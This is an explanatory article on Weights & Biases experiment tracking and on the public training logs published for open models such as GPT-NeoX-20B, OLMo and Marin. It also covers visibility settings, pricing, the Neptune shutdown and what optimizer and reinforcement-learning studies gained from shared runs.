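# Weights &amp; Biases and public training logs in AI model development

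## What Weights &amp; Biases records, how a log becomes public, and what academics get free

Weights & Biases (W&B) is a commercial service that records what happens while a machine-learning model trains. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, over many small steps to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Before training, researchers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, and they often try many combinations. Tracking these attempts by hand is tedious. With W&B, a few extra lines in the training program send the settings and results to the company's servers, which turn them into charts on a web page.

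Those pages are private unless somebody makes them public. Some developers of open models have done so, including the research collective EleutherAI with GPT-NeoX-20B and the nonprofit institute Ai2 with OLMo. A training log shows how training progressed, which the finished model's weights don't, so in principle an outsider could use one to check a developer's account of the work, or even repeat the work. How far outsiders can rely on a log depends on what goes into it, who can alter it and who can take it down.

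### The parts of a run

The basic unit in Weights & Biases (W&B) is the run, one recorded execution of a program. A long training job that stops and restarts may take up several runs. W&B's *Overview* gives a toy example of about a dozen lines of Python. The script first calls `wandb.init`, which opens a run inside a named project and gives it a unique ID and a readable name ("jolly-haze-4"). The same call passes in the config, the settings that W&B stores with the run. Here they are a learning rate of 0.01 and ten epochs, or passes through the data. Once per epoch, the script calls `run.log` with the current accuracy and loss, which produces ten points on each chart. The W&B software keeps these records in a local folder and streams them to the server in the background.

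The toy script doesn't train a model. It calculates accuracy and loss from a formula plus random noise, and the first accuracy it sends is about −0.10, although a real accuracy can't be negative. W&B logged that value anyway, because it records the numbers a script sends and leaves it to the script's writer to make sure they describe a real model.

Other parts of the record depend less on the script's author. One example is the public run page *pythia-160m-deduped*, by the user Levmckinney (2023). The run began on the evening of 28 April 2023 and finished after 3 hours, 38 minutes and 52 seconds. The page gives the exact command that launched it, including the name of the model it loaded and a batch size of two per graphics processor (GPU). It also gives the address of the code repository and the commit, which identifies the exact version of the code. The machine ran Linux and Python 3.10.6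 and had a single NVIDIA A10 GPU. The page also lists 17 config entries and a summary of 36 results.

Someone who wanted to repeat that run could get quite far by fetching the commit and typing the command, but they couldn't be sure they had the same data. The command identifies the data only by a file name, `val.jsonl`, and files with the same name can have different contents.

W&B doesn't automatically save everything needed to reproduce a model, although Weights & Biases advertises in *The system of record for your model training* that its tracking "saves everything you need to reproduce models later", and lists the commit, the settings and the model weights. Harvard's Kempner Institute, in *Reproducing W&B Runs*, advises researchers to put every value that changes a result into the config themselves, including the random seed and the dataset version. W&B records the commit automatically,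 but only if the run starts inside a repository for Git, the usual system for tracking versions of code. Otherwise, according to Weights & Biases' list of fields, that entry stays empty. W&B stores a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one point in training, only if the script saves it there. Two public logs can therefore look similar on screen but differ greatly in how much a reader can rebuild from them.

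### Projects, Reports and visibility

Every run sits in a project, and every project belongs to a user or a team. Publication happens at the level of the project. Weights & Biases offers four settings:

- **Restricted:** only invited members of the team can see the project.
- **Team:** the whole team can see it and add runs.
- **Public:** anyone who knows about the project can view it, but only the team can add to it.
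- **Open:** anyone can view it, and anyone can submit runs or Reports.

The default setting is Team. To publish a project, its owner or an administrator only has to pick Public from a menu. Weights & Biases recommends Open only for classrooms, benchmark competitions and other "non-durable contexts". An administrator can also disable Public and Open for a team's future projects, in which case members can show results to outsiders only through Reports.

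A W&B Report is a web page that combines text with live charts drawn from runs. If the project is public, anyone with the link can open the report. If the project is private, the author can create a web address containing a secret token, called a magic link. Anyone with that link can view the report without an account, while people invited by email have to log in. Visitors using a magic link can read the charts, hover over a curve for exact values, zoom, and scroll through the table of runs, but they cannot build a new chart, query the data or click through to a run.

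The difference matters a lot for checking a developer's claims. A Report from a private project contains the curves its author chose to include, while a public project exposes every run still in it, including abandoned attempts. For example, the overview page of Weights & Biases' public project *wandbot-dev* lists 3,855 runs by 11 contributors, totaling 95 days of computing.

An outsider can view the charts with only a browser, but serious analysis requires the underlying numbers, which programs can request directly through W&B's API. The instructions in Weights & Biases' *Import and export data* require an API key, which a user creates after logging in, so an outsider will probably need an account. A short script can then retrieve the config, the history (every value logged over time), the summary, the record of hardware use, any attached files and the command that started the run.

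By default, the API samples a run's history down to 500 points. For a run with 100,000 logged steps, that is one point in 200, so a loss spike that lasted a few dozen steps can be missing from the data. The `scan_history` function returns the full history.

The same API also lets the owners of a public log edit it. Weights & Biases publishes examples that set the accuracy of a finished run to 0.9, change a config entry after the fact, and add or delete files. The company says a team may want to add a setting it forgot to log. None of the published examples rewrites the step-by-step history, which makes the history somewhat better evidence than the summary next to it.

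Owners can also delete a log. According to Weights & Biases' *Team settings*, ordinary members can delete only the runs they created, while a team administrator can delete any run or project. Runs remain when their author leaves the team. According to Weights & Biases, the team has seven days to undo a deletion. Files that someone chose to delete along with a run cannot be recovered, even if the run is restored, according to Weights & Biases' *Delete runs*. A deleted run's ID cannot be reused, so nobody can put a different run at the old address.

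Hiding a public log is easier than deleting it, because it only requires switching the project from Public back to Team. If an administrator forbids outside sharing of private Reports, magic links already in circulation stop working. Outsiders have no say in either change, so anyone who plans to rely on a log held by a single host would be wise to export a copy first.

### Prices and the academic licence

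W&B sells a Pro plan to small teams and negotiates Enterprise contracts with larger ones. It also has a free plan for personal and small projects, and a free academic licence with all the features of Pro. These were the terms in Weights & Biases' *Pricing that works for everyone* as the page stood on 28 September 2026:

| | Free | Pro | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per month | $0 | from $60 | $0 |
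| Seats for model training | up to 5 | up to 10 | up to 100 |
| Storage | 5 GB | 100 GB | 200 GB |
| Weave data per month | 1 GB | 1.5 GB | up to 25 GB |
| Further storage | none listed | $0.03 per GB | $0.03 per GB |

Weave, the company's tool for tracing AI applications, records their inputs and outputs in use. It has little to do with training logs. In April 2026, a banner on the pricing page offered academics 100 GB of storage, while the questions and answers further down said 200 GB. By the end of July, Weights & Biases had changed the banner to 200 GB.

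A larger change concerned the tracked hour, W&B's billing unit. One tracked hour is one hour of wall-clock time for one recorded run, whatever the hardware. Weights & Biases was using that definition in September 2025, and in April 2026 the Pro plan still included 500 tracked hours a month, with each further hour at $1. Take a lab that keeps 20 runs going at once for a week:

20 runs × 168 hours = 3,360 tracked hours

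3,360 − 500 = 2,860 further hours, or $2,860

That charge was in addition to the subscription. The academic licence included unlimited tracked hours, so the same week cost nothing under it. Tracked hours didn't depend on the hardware used, so a single 30-day run on thousands of GPUs used 720 tracked hours and incurred just $220 in extra charges. Hours added up fastest for people running many small experiments in parallel, as much academic work does, and the exemption saved them real money.

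Unlimited tracked hours are worth less to academics now. By 31 July 2026 the company had removed the allowance, the hourly charge and the definition of a tracked hour from this pricing page, although another version of the page still had the definition in August. The academic terms still include unlimited tracked hours, but the Pro terms no longer mention hours. The $2,860 bill is therefore a historical example, and under the current terms the academic licence mainly saves the cost of the subscription, seats and storage.

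Storage is the limit that would constrain a large project. The numbers in a log take up little space. Fifty measurements at each of 100,000 steps, at eight bytes apiece, come to about 40 MB before overhead, and even the free plan has room for many such runs. But a checkpoint of a model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes 14 GB, so 14 checkpoints would nearly fill the academic allowance. Teams can stay under the limit by keeping large files in their own storage and recording only a pointer, since Weights & Biases does not count files held elsewhere.

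### Who qualifies

The academic licence is for institutions "pursuing research not connected to a for-profit entity". W&B intends it for students, professors and postdoctoral researchers, and requires an active email address from an academic institution. A collaborator without such an address does not qualify, even if they do the same work as a university postdoc.

It is less clear whether nonprofits qualify. A research institute with no shareholders and no students meets the nonprofit requirement but may not count as academic, and the published terms do not define an academic institution. They also do not explain what counts as a connection to a company, which could matter to a doctoral student with industry funding. W&B may well make exceptions when people ask, but applicants cannot tell from the rules whether it does.

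A volunteer collective of thirty people exceeds the seat limits of both the free and Pro plans, so it would need an Enterprise contract at a negotiated price. It could instead set its project to Open, which lets anyone submit runs without joining the team, but the company advises against this setting for anything meant to last. The free plan is enough for an independent researcher working alone to record and store ordinary logs. W&B also allows one person to run its server on their own machine at no charge for personal projects.

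How long the academic offer lasts is up to W&B's owner, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. CoreWeave agreed to buy W&B in early March 2025 (*Weights & Biases to be Acquired by CoreWeave*, 2025, from Orrick, the seller's law firm) and announced the completed purchase on 5 May (CoreWeave, 2025). In its statement to customers, CoreWeave promised to keep W&B usable with any infrastructure provider and any framework, but made no promise to academic users. W&B's own slogan, *Free for students, educators, and academic researchers. Always*, comes closest to such a promise but specifies no amounts.

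CoreWeave has since begun to make the product part of its own range. *AI inference gets a full stack as CoreWeave launches Forge* (Anthony, 2026) reported the launch of Forge, a set of managed AI services, in October 2026. CoreWeave (2026) now lists W&B's training tracker as one part of Forge, which has a separate pricing page. The same site has a link for academic researchers that advertises "access to GPU cloud and AI tooling" and leads to a login page for a W&B academic application. Free GPU time would be worth far more to most university labs than free logging, but CoreWeave doesn't say beside the link how much access it offers or on what conditions.

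## Training logs released with open models: EleutherAI, Ai2 and Marin

GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model with 20 billion weights, is an early example of a large open model with a public training log. EleutherAI (2022) released the weights for download on 9 February 2022. It had trained the model on GPUs provided by CoreWeave, which bought W&B three years later. In the paper *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) cite two W&B Reports as evidence for a design choice, so readers can look at the experiments behind it.

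### The evidence for partial rotation

Rotary position embeddings let a model keep track of word order. The model rotates the vectors it compares when relating one token to another, each by an angle that depends on its token's position, so the comparison depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Black and colleagues rotated only the first 25% of each vector's dimensions, because their initial experiments suggested that this struck the best balance between performance and computational efficiency.

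One of the Reports, *Partial Rotary Tests v2*, dates from April 2021 and compares small models whose vectors have 64 dimensions. EleutherAI rotated 16 of the dimensions in one model, 32 in another and all 64 in a third. It also trained a baseline that learned a separate vector for each position, and a variant that rotated 16 dimensions in only every other layer. The other Report belongs to a different user. A February 2022 draft of *GPT-NeoX-20B* links to it with a magic link, so outsiders could lose access to that half of the evidence.

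The paper doesn't give the size of these tests. Four years later, in *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential*, Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026) inferred from the public logs that the tests used a model of 124 million weights, trained on 82 million tokens. That is very little evidence for a setting that EleutherAI then used in a model 160 times larger and that later models also adopted. Khan and colleagues knew of no other published discussion of how much to rotate.

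Khan and colleagues therefore ran the comparison again with models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, rotating between 0% and 100% of the dimensions. Every setting from 10% upward reached nearly the same loss. Models with no rotation, or with only two rotated dimensions, did worse. The 10% model began to fall slightly behind at 8,192 tokens, the longest sequences they tried. So EleutherAI's 25% was a safe choice, although the 2021 tests were too small to establish that. Khan and colleagues could see the size of those tests in the logs without having to ask EleutherAI.

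### Reconstructing the 20B run from a config

The config of a large run contains enough information to estimate how much text and compute the run needed. A good example is in the public group *20B_fork_xlf3tbsd*, whose runs branched off from the main training of GPT-NeoX-20B.

The model was too large for one GPU. According to the config, EleutherAI divided its layers into four consecutive stages and split each layer in two, so one copy of the model took up eight GPUs. A comment in the file mentions 96 GPUs. Each copy processed 32 batches of four 2,048-token sequences before each weight update. EleutherAI planned to train for 150,000 steps.

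96 ÷ (4 × 2) = 12 copies of the model

12 × 4 × 32 = 1,536 sequences per step

1,536 × 2,048 = 3,145,728 tokens per step

3,145,728 × 150,000 ≈ 472 billion tokens

A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at six operations per weight per token, two for the prediction and four for working out the corrections:

6 × 20 billion × 472 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10²² operations

At this scale, the 82 million tokens of the rotation tests amount to 26 steps.

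The paper supports most of this. Black and colleagues describe twelve servers with eight GPUs each, which makes 96 GPUs and one copy of the model per server. They report about 3.15 million tokens per step, "or 1538 contexts". The config gives 1,536, which must be right because 1,538 sequences can't be divided equally among twelve copies. The paper's figure probably comes from dividing the rounded 3.15 million by 2,048, the number of tokens in each context.

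Training speed and time provide a second way to estimate the computing used. The paper gives a speed of 117 trillion operations per second per GPU, and Black and colleagues reported 1,830 hours of training in the draft. On 96 GPUs, that comes to about 7.4 × 10²² operations, 30% more than the rule of thumb gives. The difference is probably due to activation checkpointing, which the config shows EleutherAI had switched on. It saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. This adds a second prediction pass, which raises the factor in the rule of thumb from six to eight and the estimate to 7.5 × 10²².

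Elsewhere the sources disagree:

| | Config of the fork | Config printed in the draft | Text of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.000097 | 0.000097 | 0.0000097 |
| Final learning rate | 0.0000105 | 0.0000097 | 10% of the peak |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sequences per step, on 96 GPUs | 1,536 | 1,536 | 1,538 |
| Planned steps | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |

The learning rate in the paper's text is almost certainly a misprint. It is a tenth of the rate in both configs and matches the rate the draft's config sets for the end of training. Anyone who repeated the run from the text alone would have trained the model far too slowly.

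The difference in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, seems deliberate. The fork loaded checkpoints from the main run's folder and saved its own elsewhere. In the draft, Black and colleagues wondered whether their value of 0.01 was worse than the 0.1 OpenAI used for GPT-3, and the fork may have been a test of that.

All of these calculations use planned figures. The runs in the group lasted about four days and eight hours each, and their run times differ by only seconds, so they are probably parallel records of one job and shouldn't be added together. At the main run's average of 44 seconds per step, the job would have completed around 8,500 steps, or 6% of the 150,000 in its config. The GPU count is even weaker evidence because it appears in a comment, which the training program ignores. It would have stayed at 96 even if someone had launched the job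 on 48 GPUs. The totals can be attributed to GPT-NeoX-20B only because the paper independently confirms them.

A config can also mislead readers even when it is accurate. The GPT-NeoX-20B config contains the setting `gpt_j_residual: true`, named after GPT-J, an earlier EleutherAI model in which two parts of each layer share one normalization step. Because of an oversight in the code, each part has its own step in GPT-NeoX-20B, which a reader of the config would have had no reason to suspect. Black and colleagues noticed the mistake when training was too far along to restart, and disclosed it in the paper. Smaller experiments suggested that it made no difference to performance.

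The main run has a public Report, *GPT-NeoX 20B Pretraining*, with curves that extend past 140,000 steps. According to a note at the top, EleutherAI logged test scores for only part of training, so the curves understate the finished model's performance. The note lists final scores, including 0.720 on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. Two other scores are still marked "to do".

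### Ai2's combined runs

Ai2 treated the training logs as part of the release. *OLMo* (Walsh, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) lists "W&B Logs" on its first page, next to the links for the weights, code and data. The logs came slightly later than the model, as Ai2's February 2024 launch post described the full training logs and W&B reports as "coming soon".

Ai2 trained two versions of the 7-billion-weight model on different hardware to check that its code worked equally well on both. It trained one on 216 NVIDIA GPUs from the company MosaicML and the other on AMD GPUs in the LUMI supercomputer. The public run page of the second, Ai2's *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T* (2024), lists a run time of 20 minutes and 27 seconds on a machine with 64 processor cores and no GPU. The results include the number 1,912,841,699,328, which appears to be a count of tokens, far too many to train on in that time.

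The command on the page ran a script called `combine_wandb_runs.py`. The script evidently merged the many runs of one long training job into a single record, so W&B logged the machine and run time of the merge rather than of the training. The curves in the matching Report, *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, come from a set of 24 runs.

The results on the page do seem to come from the training. Walsh and colleagues give a batch size of about 4 million tokens, or 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and the token count on the page is exactly 456,057 such batches. It isn't a whole number of the slightly larger batches, of 2,160 sequences, that the paper lists in its comparison with other models. Two other results, 2.0855 and 8.0488, match as loss and perplexity, since *e* to the power of 2.0855 is 8.0488. Perplexity is another common measure of how badly a model predicts text. The page therefore shows a believable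 final training loss of about 2.09, alongside an unrelated run time and hardware list.

Ai2 did the same with a later version. The page for *OLMo-1.7-7B-anneal* (2024) covers a final stretch of training on a planned 50 billion tokens. It lists a runtime of 18 minutes, four NVIDIA A100 GPUs and a script named `copy_wandb_runs.py`. These GPUs are easier to mistake for the training hardware, because four A100s look plausible for that purpose.

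The same caution applies to the commit on these pages, because it belongs to the copying script. It contains Ai2's code as it stood in February or April 2024, which may differ from the code that trained the model.

Even without copying, a run page can list hardware that didn't run the model. EleutherAI's *20B eval* (2021) lists one GeForce RTX 3080, a graphics card for gaming PCs, and a config that points to the 20B checkpoints. At two bytes each, 20 billion weights take up 40 GB, several times what that card can hold. The card was most likely in the computer used to launch the job. A model's paper is a better source for its hardware than the run page.

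The logs contain details useful to readers of the paper. Walsh and colleagues report that the two 7B models performed almost identically after 2 trillion tokens. In the Report *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, Ai2 added that the LUMI run, unlike the other run, had a series of "fast spikes", sudden jumps in the loss that soon went away. Ai2 let the run continue because it always recovered, and later attributed the spikes to unlucky random starting weights. Such spikes can be harmless, which is useful to know when planning a similar run.

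Ai2 also tested the model on many tasks every 1,000 steps, which helps explain why the run page has 2,127 summary entries, compared with 36 for the small Pythia run described earlier. According to Walsh and colleagues, outsiders can also use the published files to reconstruct the order of the data and the exact contents of every batch, which they could not do with only a file name in a config.

### OLMo 2 and the move to Comet

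Ai2 organized the links better for OLMo 2, the next generation. A table in the *OLMo* code repository lists a checkpoint, a config file and a W&B link for each training run of the 1B, 7B and 13B models. Ai2 trained the models in two stages, first on 4 or 5 trillion tokens of mostly web text and then on a much smaller amount of high-quality text. It repeated the second stage with the data in different orders and published every repeat, so readers can see how much the results depend on the order of the data.

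The finished 7B and 13B models have no log of their own because Ai2 made them by averaging the weights from repeated runs of the second training stage, three for the 7B model and four for the 13B. The table has the remark "no config, we just averaged the weights in Python" in place of a config for that step. Anyone with the checkpoints can repeat the averaging. For the 1B model, Ai2 instead kept the last checkpoint from one of its three second-stage runs.

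The table has at least one apparent error, since it gives the same step number, 11,931, for 13B checkpoints trained on 100 billion and on 300 billion tokens. At the 8.4 million tokens per step implied by the other entries, 300 billion tokens would take around 35,800 steps. Readers could check the number against the step axis of the linked log.

Ai2 trained the largest OLMo 2 model, which has 32 billion parameters, with new software and published its training record as a report on Comet, a competitor of W&B. Comparing all four OLMo 2 sizes therefore requires both services, and a script written for W&B's API can't fetch the 32B data. The original repository is no longer active, and Ai2 directs readers to the OLMo-core repository for its later models.

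### Marin's open experiments

EleutherAI and Ai2 mostly published their logs alongside a finished model. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford and went public in 2025, publishes its experiments while they run. A researcher first describes the planned experiment in an issue, a public discussion thread on the code-sharing site GitHub. Other people review the code, and the run then appears live on W&B, where it stays even if it fails. Because the plan is public before anyone knows the result, the team can't quietly change the question afterward.

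Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* collects the results. A typical entry links to the issue, a W&B Report and sometimes a browser for the training data, and ends with a one-line conclusion, for example that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 is the best of those tried. A script generates the list and people edit it by hand. The list leaves out any experiment without a run or a Report, so an idea that the team dropped before running it appears only on GitHub.

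Hall's *Olmo 7B Replication* describes an early Marin experiment that attempted to train Ai2's OLMo 7B again with the same tokenizer and version 1.7 of Dolma, Ai2's training data. The architecture was almost the same, but Marin used a different normalization method, so a difference between the two loss curves could come from that change, the software or chance.

A problem with Marin's 8B model illustrates its approach. Near the end of training, developers usually lower the learning rate toward zero, a phase called the cooldown. After finishing one cooldown, Marin tried a deeper one, with an even lower learning rate, to see whether the model would respond better to later training on example answers. The loss slowly rose during the deeper cooldown, when it should have kept falling.

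The team first reset the optimizer, the part of the program that uses past corrections to decide the next one. Neither that nor removing weight decay helped. They then began to log the norm, or overall size, of the weights in each part of the model, and found that the output layer's norm was growing. This layer produces the logits, one raw score for every possible next token, which the model converts into probabilities.

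Ordinary loss does little to prevent this kind of drift. If every logit rises by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, and neither does the loss. The fix was an extra penalty, the z-loss, that depends on the level of the logits:

z-loss = 0.0001 × (log *Z*)²

*Z* is the sum of *e* raised to the power of each logit. If log *Z* is 10, the penalty is only 0.01, too small to matter much. If log *Z* reaches 100, the penalty is 1, which is large next to a typical loss of around 2, so training pushes the logits back down. With this penalty the cooldown worked. Marin concluded that z-loss can mitigate "exploding logits in deep parts of cooldown", and a later issue was about whether to use it by default.

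A conventional paper might have listed only the z-loss setting, 0.0001, without explaining what the penalty was for or mentioning that two more obvious remedies had failed. The public record also shows that although the loss curve revealed a problem, the team could see the cause only after logging a quantity it hadn't been tracking.

### How other open releases compare

Most developers of open models have published much less. In their survey of earlier releases, Walsh and colleagues noted that Mistral had provided the weights of its 8x7B model and a brief report. MosaicML described the data mix for its MPT model but did not release the data, and Falcon's developers released part of theirs. Walsh and colleagues considered BLOOM and Pythia, EleutherAI's later family of models, the most open of these, with training code, data and checkpoints. They also said that another project, LLM360, had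 goals similar to their own.

A small team can publish training logs without the resources of an institute like Ai2. Khan and colleagues, four researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and Microsoft, released the code and trained models from their rotation study and put the loss curves in a public W&B project. The paper lists the model sizes and token counts, so readers don't have to infer them from the logs.

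## How closed labs, academics and alignment researchers used it

W&B users can keep their logs private or publish them, so the software suits both labs that disclose little about their training and academics who link the numbers in a paper to the runs behind them.

### Testimonials from closed labs

Peter Welinder, then a vice president at OpenAI, said, "We use W&B for pretty much all of our model training." The quote appears in Weights & Biases' *Emergent Foundation Model Program*, a page advertising a 12-month plan with enterprise support for newly founded developers of large general-purpose models. On the same page, Heinrich Küttler of Meta's AI research lab praises the ease of sharing results and the long-term storage of logs, and Ellie Evans of Cohere says W&B lets the company examine all its candidate models at once.

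These undated testimonials are on the seller's own site, and a seller chooses which customers to quote. A similar Weights & Biases page, *Train large scale models and craft the perfect prompts*, includes screenshots with file names dated 16 December 2022, so the company probably made it around then or later.

In Weights & Biases' interview *Why Experiment Tracking is Crucial to OpenAI*, the speaker describes comparing a colleague's runs with their own and downloading the model she trained without having to ask where it was. Old runs stayed available as baselines for new ones, and the hardware charts helped the team avoid wasting machine time. Only colleagues benefited from these logs, though outsiders want much the same from public ones.

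The dated material is less informative about OpenAI's own training. In February 2022, Biewald interviewed Welinder for W&B's podcast about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples (Biewald 2022, *Peter & Boris — Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3*). A W&B press release that quotes Welinder is also about customers who fine-tune OpenAI's models.

### OpenAI and Neptune

OpenAI (2025) announced on 3 December that it had agreed to buy Neptune, a competitor of Weights & Biases that also made a tool for tracking training runs. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025), OpenAI had used Neptune's tools for more than a year to compare versions of its models. Bloomberg also cited a report that the price was under $400 million in stock. Welinder's "pretty much all" may no longer have been true by then, although different teams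 could have used different trackers.

*We are joining OpenAI* (Niedźwiedź, 2025), by Neptune's founder, quotes OpenAI researcher Szymon Sidor describing Neptune as "a metrics dashboard company". OpenAI evidently considered such a dashboard important enough to own. It said it had worked with Neptune on tools to compare thousands of runs, analyze measurements across a model's layers and find problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, planned to integrate them "deep into our training stack".

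Everyone else had three months to leave. Neptune (2025) provided an export tool and guides for moving to other services, offered refunds for unused time, and said it would not transfer customer content to OpenAI. Weights & Biases published its own guide for customers leaving Neptune. Neptune switched off its hosted service on 6 March 2026 and then permanently deleted all the data still on it, including runs, charts, reports and uploaded files. The data cannot be recovered, according to Neptune's *Service shutdown overview*.

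Neptune had claimed on its website that more than 60,000 researchers used it, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Those who exported in time kept their logged data, but any link from a paper to a chart on Neptune's servers is now dead.

### Stability AI's Report

Stability AI, which develops open-weight models, wanted "more and more open runs" so that outsiders could follow their progress, according to Emad Mostaque, its chief executive at the time, on Weights & Biases' page for large-model teams.

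Stability AI published at least one model's technical report as a W&B Report. The model, StableLM-3B-4E1T, has 2.8 billion weights, and the company began training it in August 2023. Its model card links to the Report, at Stability AI's own W&B address, for full details of the data and training. The link contains an access token, and a team's administrator can switch off "magic links" of this kind, so readers depend on Stability AI for continued access to the main account of how it trained the model.

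The card itself preserves some of the essentials. Stability AI trained on 1 trillion tokens four times over, using 256 NVIDIA A100 GPUs for about 30 days. The same rule of thumb as for GPT-NeoX-20B gives a rough check:

6 × 2.8 billion × 4 trillion ≈ 6.7 × 10²² operations

256 GPUs × 30 days ≈ 664 million GPU-seconds

6.7 × 10²² ÷ 664 million ≈ 101 trillion operations per second per GPU

That is close to the 117 trillion EleutherAI reported for GPT-NeoX-20B, so the card's figures are at least consistent with each other. Stability AI used a modified version of EleutherAI's training software and copied its choice to rotate only 25% of each vector's dimensions.

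Stability AI described its next generation of models in a conventional paper, *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (Bellagente, Tow and colleagues, 2024), which has no live charts but is a document that anyone can save.

### Linking a result to its run

Academics have more reason to publish their logs, and the free academic licence removes most of the cost. A paper normally reports the best result for each method and leaves out the many runs that led to it. If the project is public, researchers can link to the relevant run beside each figure or table row.

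A good example is a comparison of optimizers that the Marin project hosted. Most language model developers use the optimizer AdamW, and inventors of rivals have often claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many of these claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. They tested eleven optimizers including AdamW (ten according to the abstract) on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights.

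They tuned each optimizer separately. They started with settings close to those its inventors recommended, changed one setting at a time, tried every value on a list, and kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change met that threshold. For AdamW, the settings included the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and warmup, the period at the start when the learning rate rises to its peak. The full search took too much compute for the larger models, so they retuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale. For the 1.2-billion-weight model, they predicted those values from a formula fitted to the smaller models.

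They then measured speed in training data:

speedup = tokens AdamW needs ÷ tokens the other optimizer needs, for the same loss

An optimizer that needs 10 billion tokens to reach a loss that AdamW reaches with 13 billion has a speedup of 1.3.

Raising AdamW's learning rate from 0.0006, a value that earlier studies had taken from GPT-3, to 0.008 made training about twice as fast on a small model. That alone could account for many of the speedups claimed for rival optimizers. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and the best were only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights. The fastest optimizers also do extra work at each step, up to about 10% in a good implementation, which could cancel most of a 1.1 times speedup in actual training time. At the largest size tested, their lower loss didn't lead to better average scores on other tasks either.

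The public runs make the tuning visible. In slides about the study, Wen and colleagues list 19 AdamW runs of the 130-million-weight model, with a W&B link for each. A few of the rows:

| Change from the best settings | Final loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.529 |
| Learning rate 0.016 instead of 0.008 | 3.538 |
| Learning rate 0.032 | 7.781 |
| Warmup of 1,000 steps instead of 2,000 | 3.532 |
| Warmup of 500 steps | 7.452 |
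| No weight decay | 3.545 |

Doubling the learning rate did almost no harm, but doubling it again ruined the run. A reader can open the failed run to see when it went wrong, which the final loss of 7.781 doesn't show.

The links also help identify a probable labeling mistake. Another table in the slides, also labeled as the 130-million-weight model, shows AdamW reaching a loss of 3.263. The linked table shows 3.534 with nearly identical settings, far too large a difference for the same model. In the paper, Wen and colleagues introduce the example as a 300-million-weight model, which fits the lower loss much better. The linked runs have "130m" in their names, so the other table is most likely the mislabeled one.

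An earlier version of the study, from May 2025, is still online as a W&B Report titled *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. It has sets of runs under its findings, including 79 runs under the experiments with the largest model. Its summary lists a 30–40% speedup for the best optimizers but does not include the drop to 10% that became a main result of the paper, so readers can see that the claim became more modest as the work went on.

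Wen and colleagues also found that the loss curves of two optimizers could cross several times as the learning rate fell. This can mislead people who watch live logs, because the optimizer that is ahead halfway through a run may well finish behind.

### Two studies that disagree

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi made a similar comparison in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) but reached a different ranking. The optimizers AdEMAMix and MARS did best on their 720-million-weight model, ahead of Muon, which was one of the fastest in the other study. These results led the developers of the Swiss open model Apertus to choose AdEMAMix for its versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

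Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens per step, while Wen and colleagues never used fewer than 400,000. Small batches give noisier corrections, and MARS and AdEMAMix are designed to average out noise. But the 720-million-weight experiments used a million tokens per step, so batch size can't explain those results. For these, Wen and colleagues point to learning rates. They had tuned theirs more extensively and set them two to eight times as high on their own 520-million-weight models.

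That explanation comes from one of the two teams, but both published their runs, so anyone can test parts of it. A third group could look up each run's batch size and learning rate, compare runs with matching settings, and then run only the missing combinations. This would be slower with Semenov and colleagues' W&B Report, which attaches the same 1,478 runs to many charts, so readers may have to filter them to find the relevant ones.

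In the Report, Semenov and colleagues also found that z-loss, the penalty that fixed a problem in the cooldown of Marin's 8B model, neither lowered the final loss nor reduced spikes. The two findings are compatible because Marin's problem appeared in a much larger model, at an unusually low learning rate. Together they suggest that z-loss fixes a particular fault and won't improve every run.

### Shared baselines in reinforcement learning

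Public logs can also save other researchers from repeating old experiments. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, such as points in a video game. Papers in the field usually show learning curves but seldom provide the numbers behind them, so anyone with a new method has to rerun the old methods to compare them.

*Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) collected reinforcement learning runs from a dozen software libraries in a shared W&B account. The abstract gives the total as "more than 25,000" runs, while the body gives "nearly 25,000". The recorded time was 72,000 hours, a little over eight years, or about three hours per run.

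For runs from one of these libraries, CleanRL, a tool prints the commands to repeat the experiment. The commands install the same versions of the supporting software, download the original script and start it with the same settings and random seed. Most run pages offer much less than this, but the commands fetch their files from W&B's servers, so they would stop working if the project disappeared.

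In one test of the collection, Huang and colleagues changed how PPO, a popular learning method, estimates future reward. They used existing runs for the standard PPO results and trained only the modified version, three times in each of 15 environments. The change made PPO worse on Atari games and had little effect on simulated robots and other physics tasks. The comparison took 45 new runs instead of about 90.

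The developers of Cleanba, a faster system for reinforcement learning, wanted to compare it with an older one, but the raw results of earlier work weren't available. They had to rerun the older methods, and then added those runs to the collection. W&B had recorded time and hardware as well as scores, so they could use the logs to support their claim about speed. They couldn't have done this with only a curve of score against training steps.

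Huang and colleagues acknowledge problems with pooling. Libraries use different names for the same measurement and evaluate their programs differently, and the collection has no version history for its runs. A careless user could easily plot two curves together that measure different things.

### Alignment research

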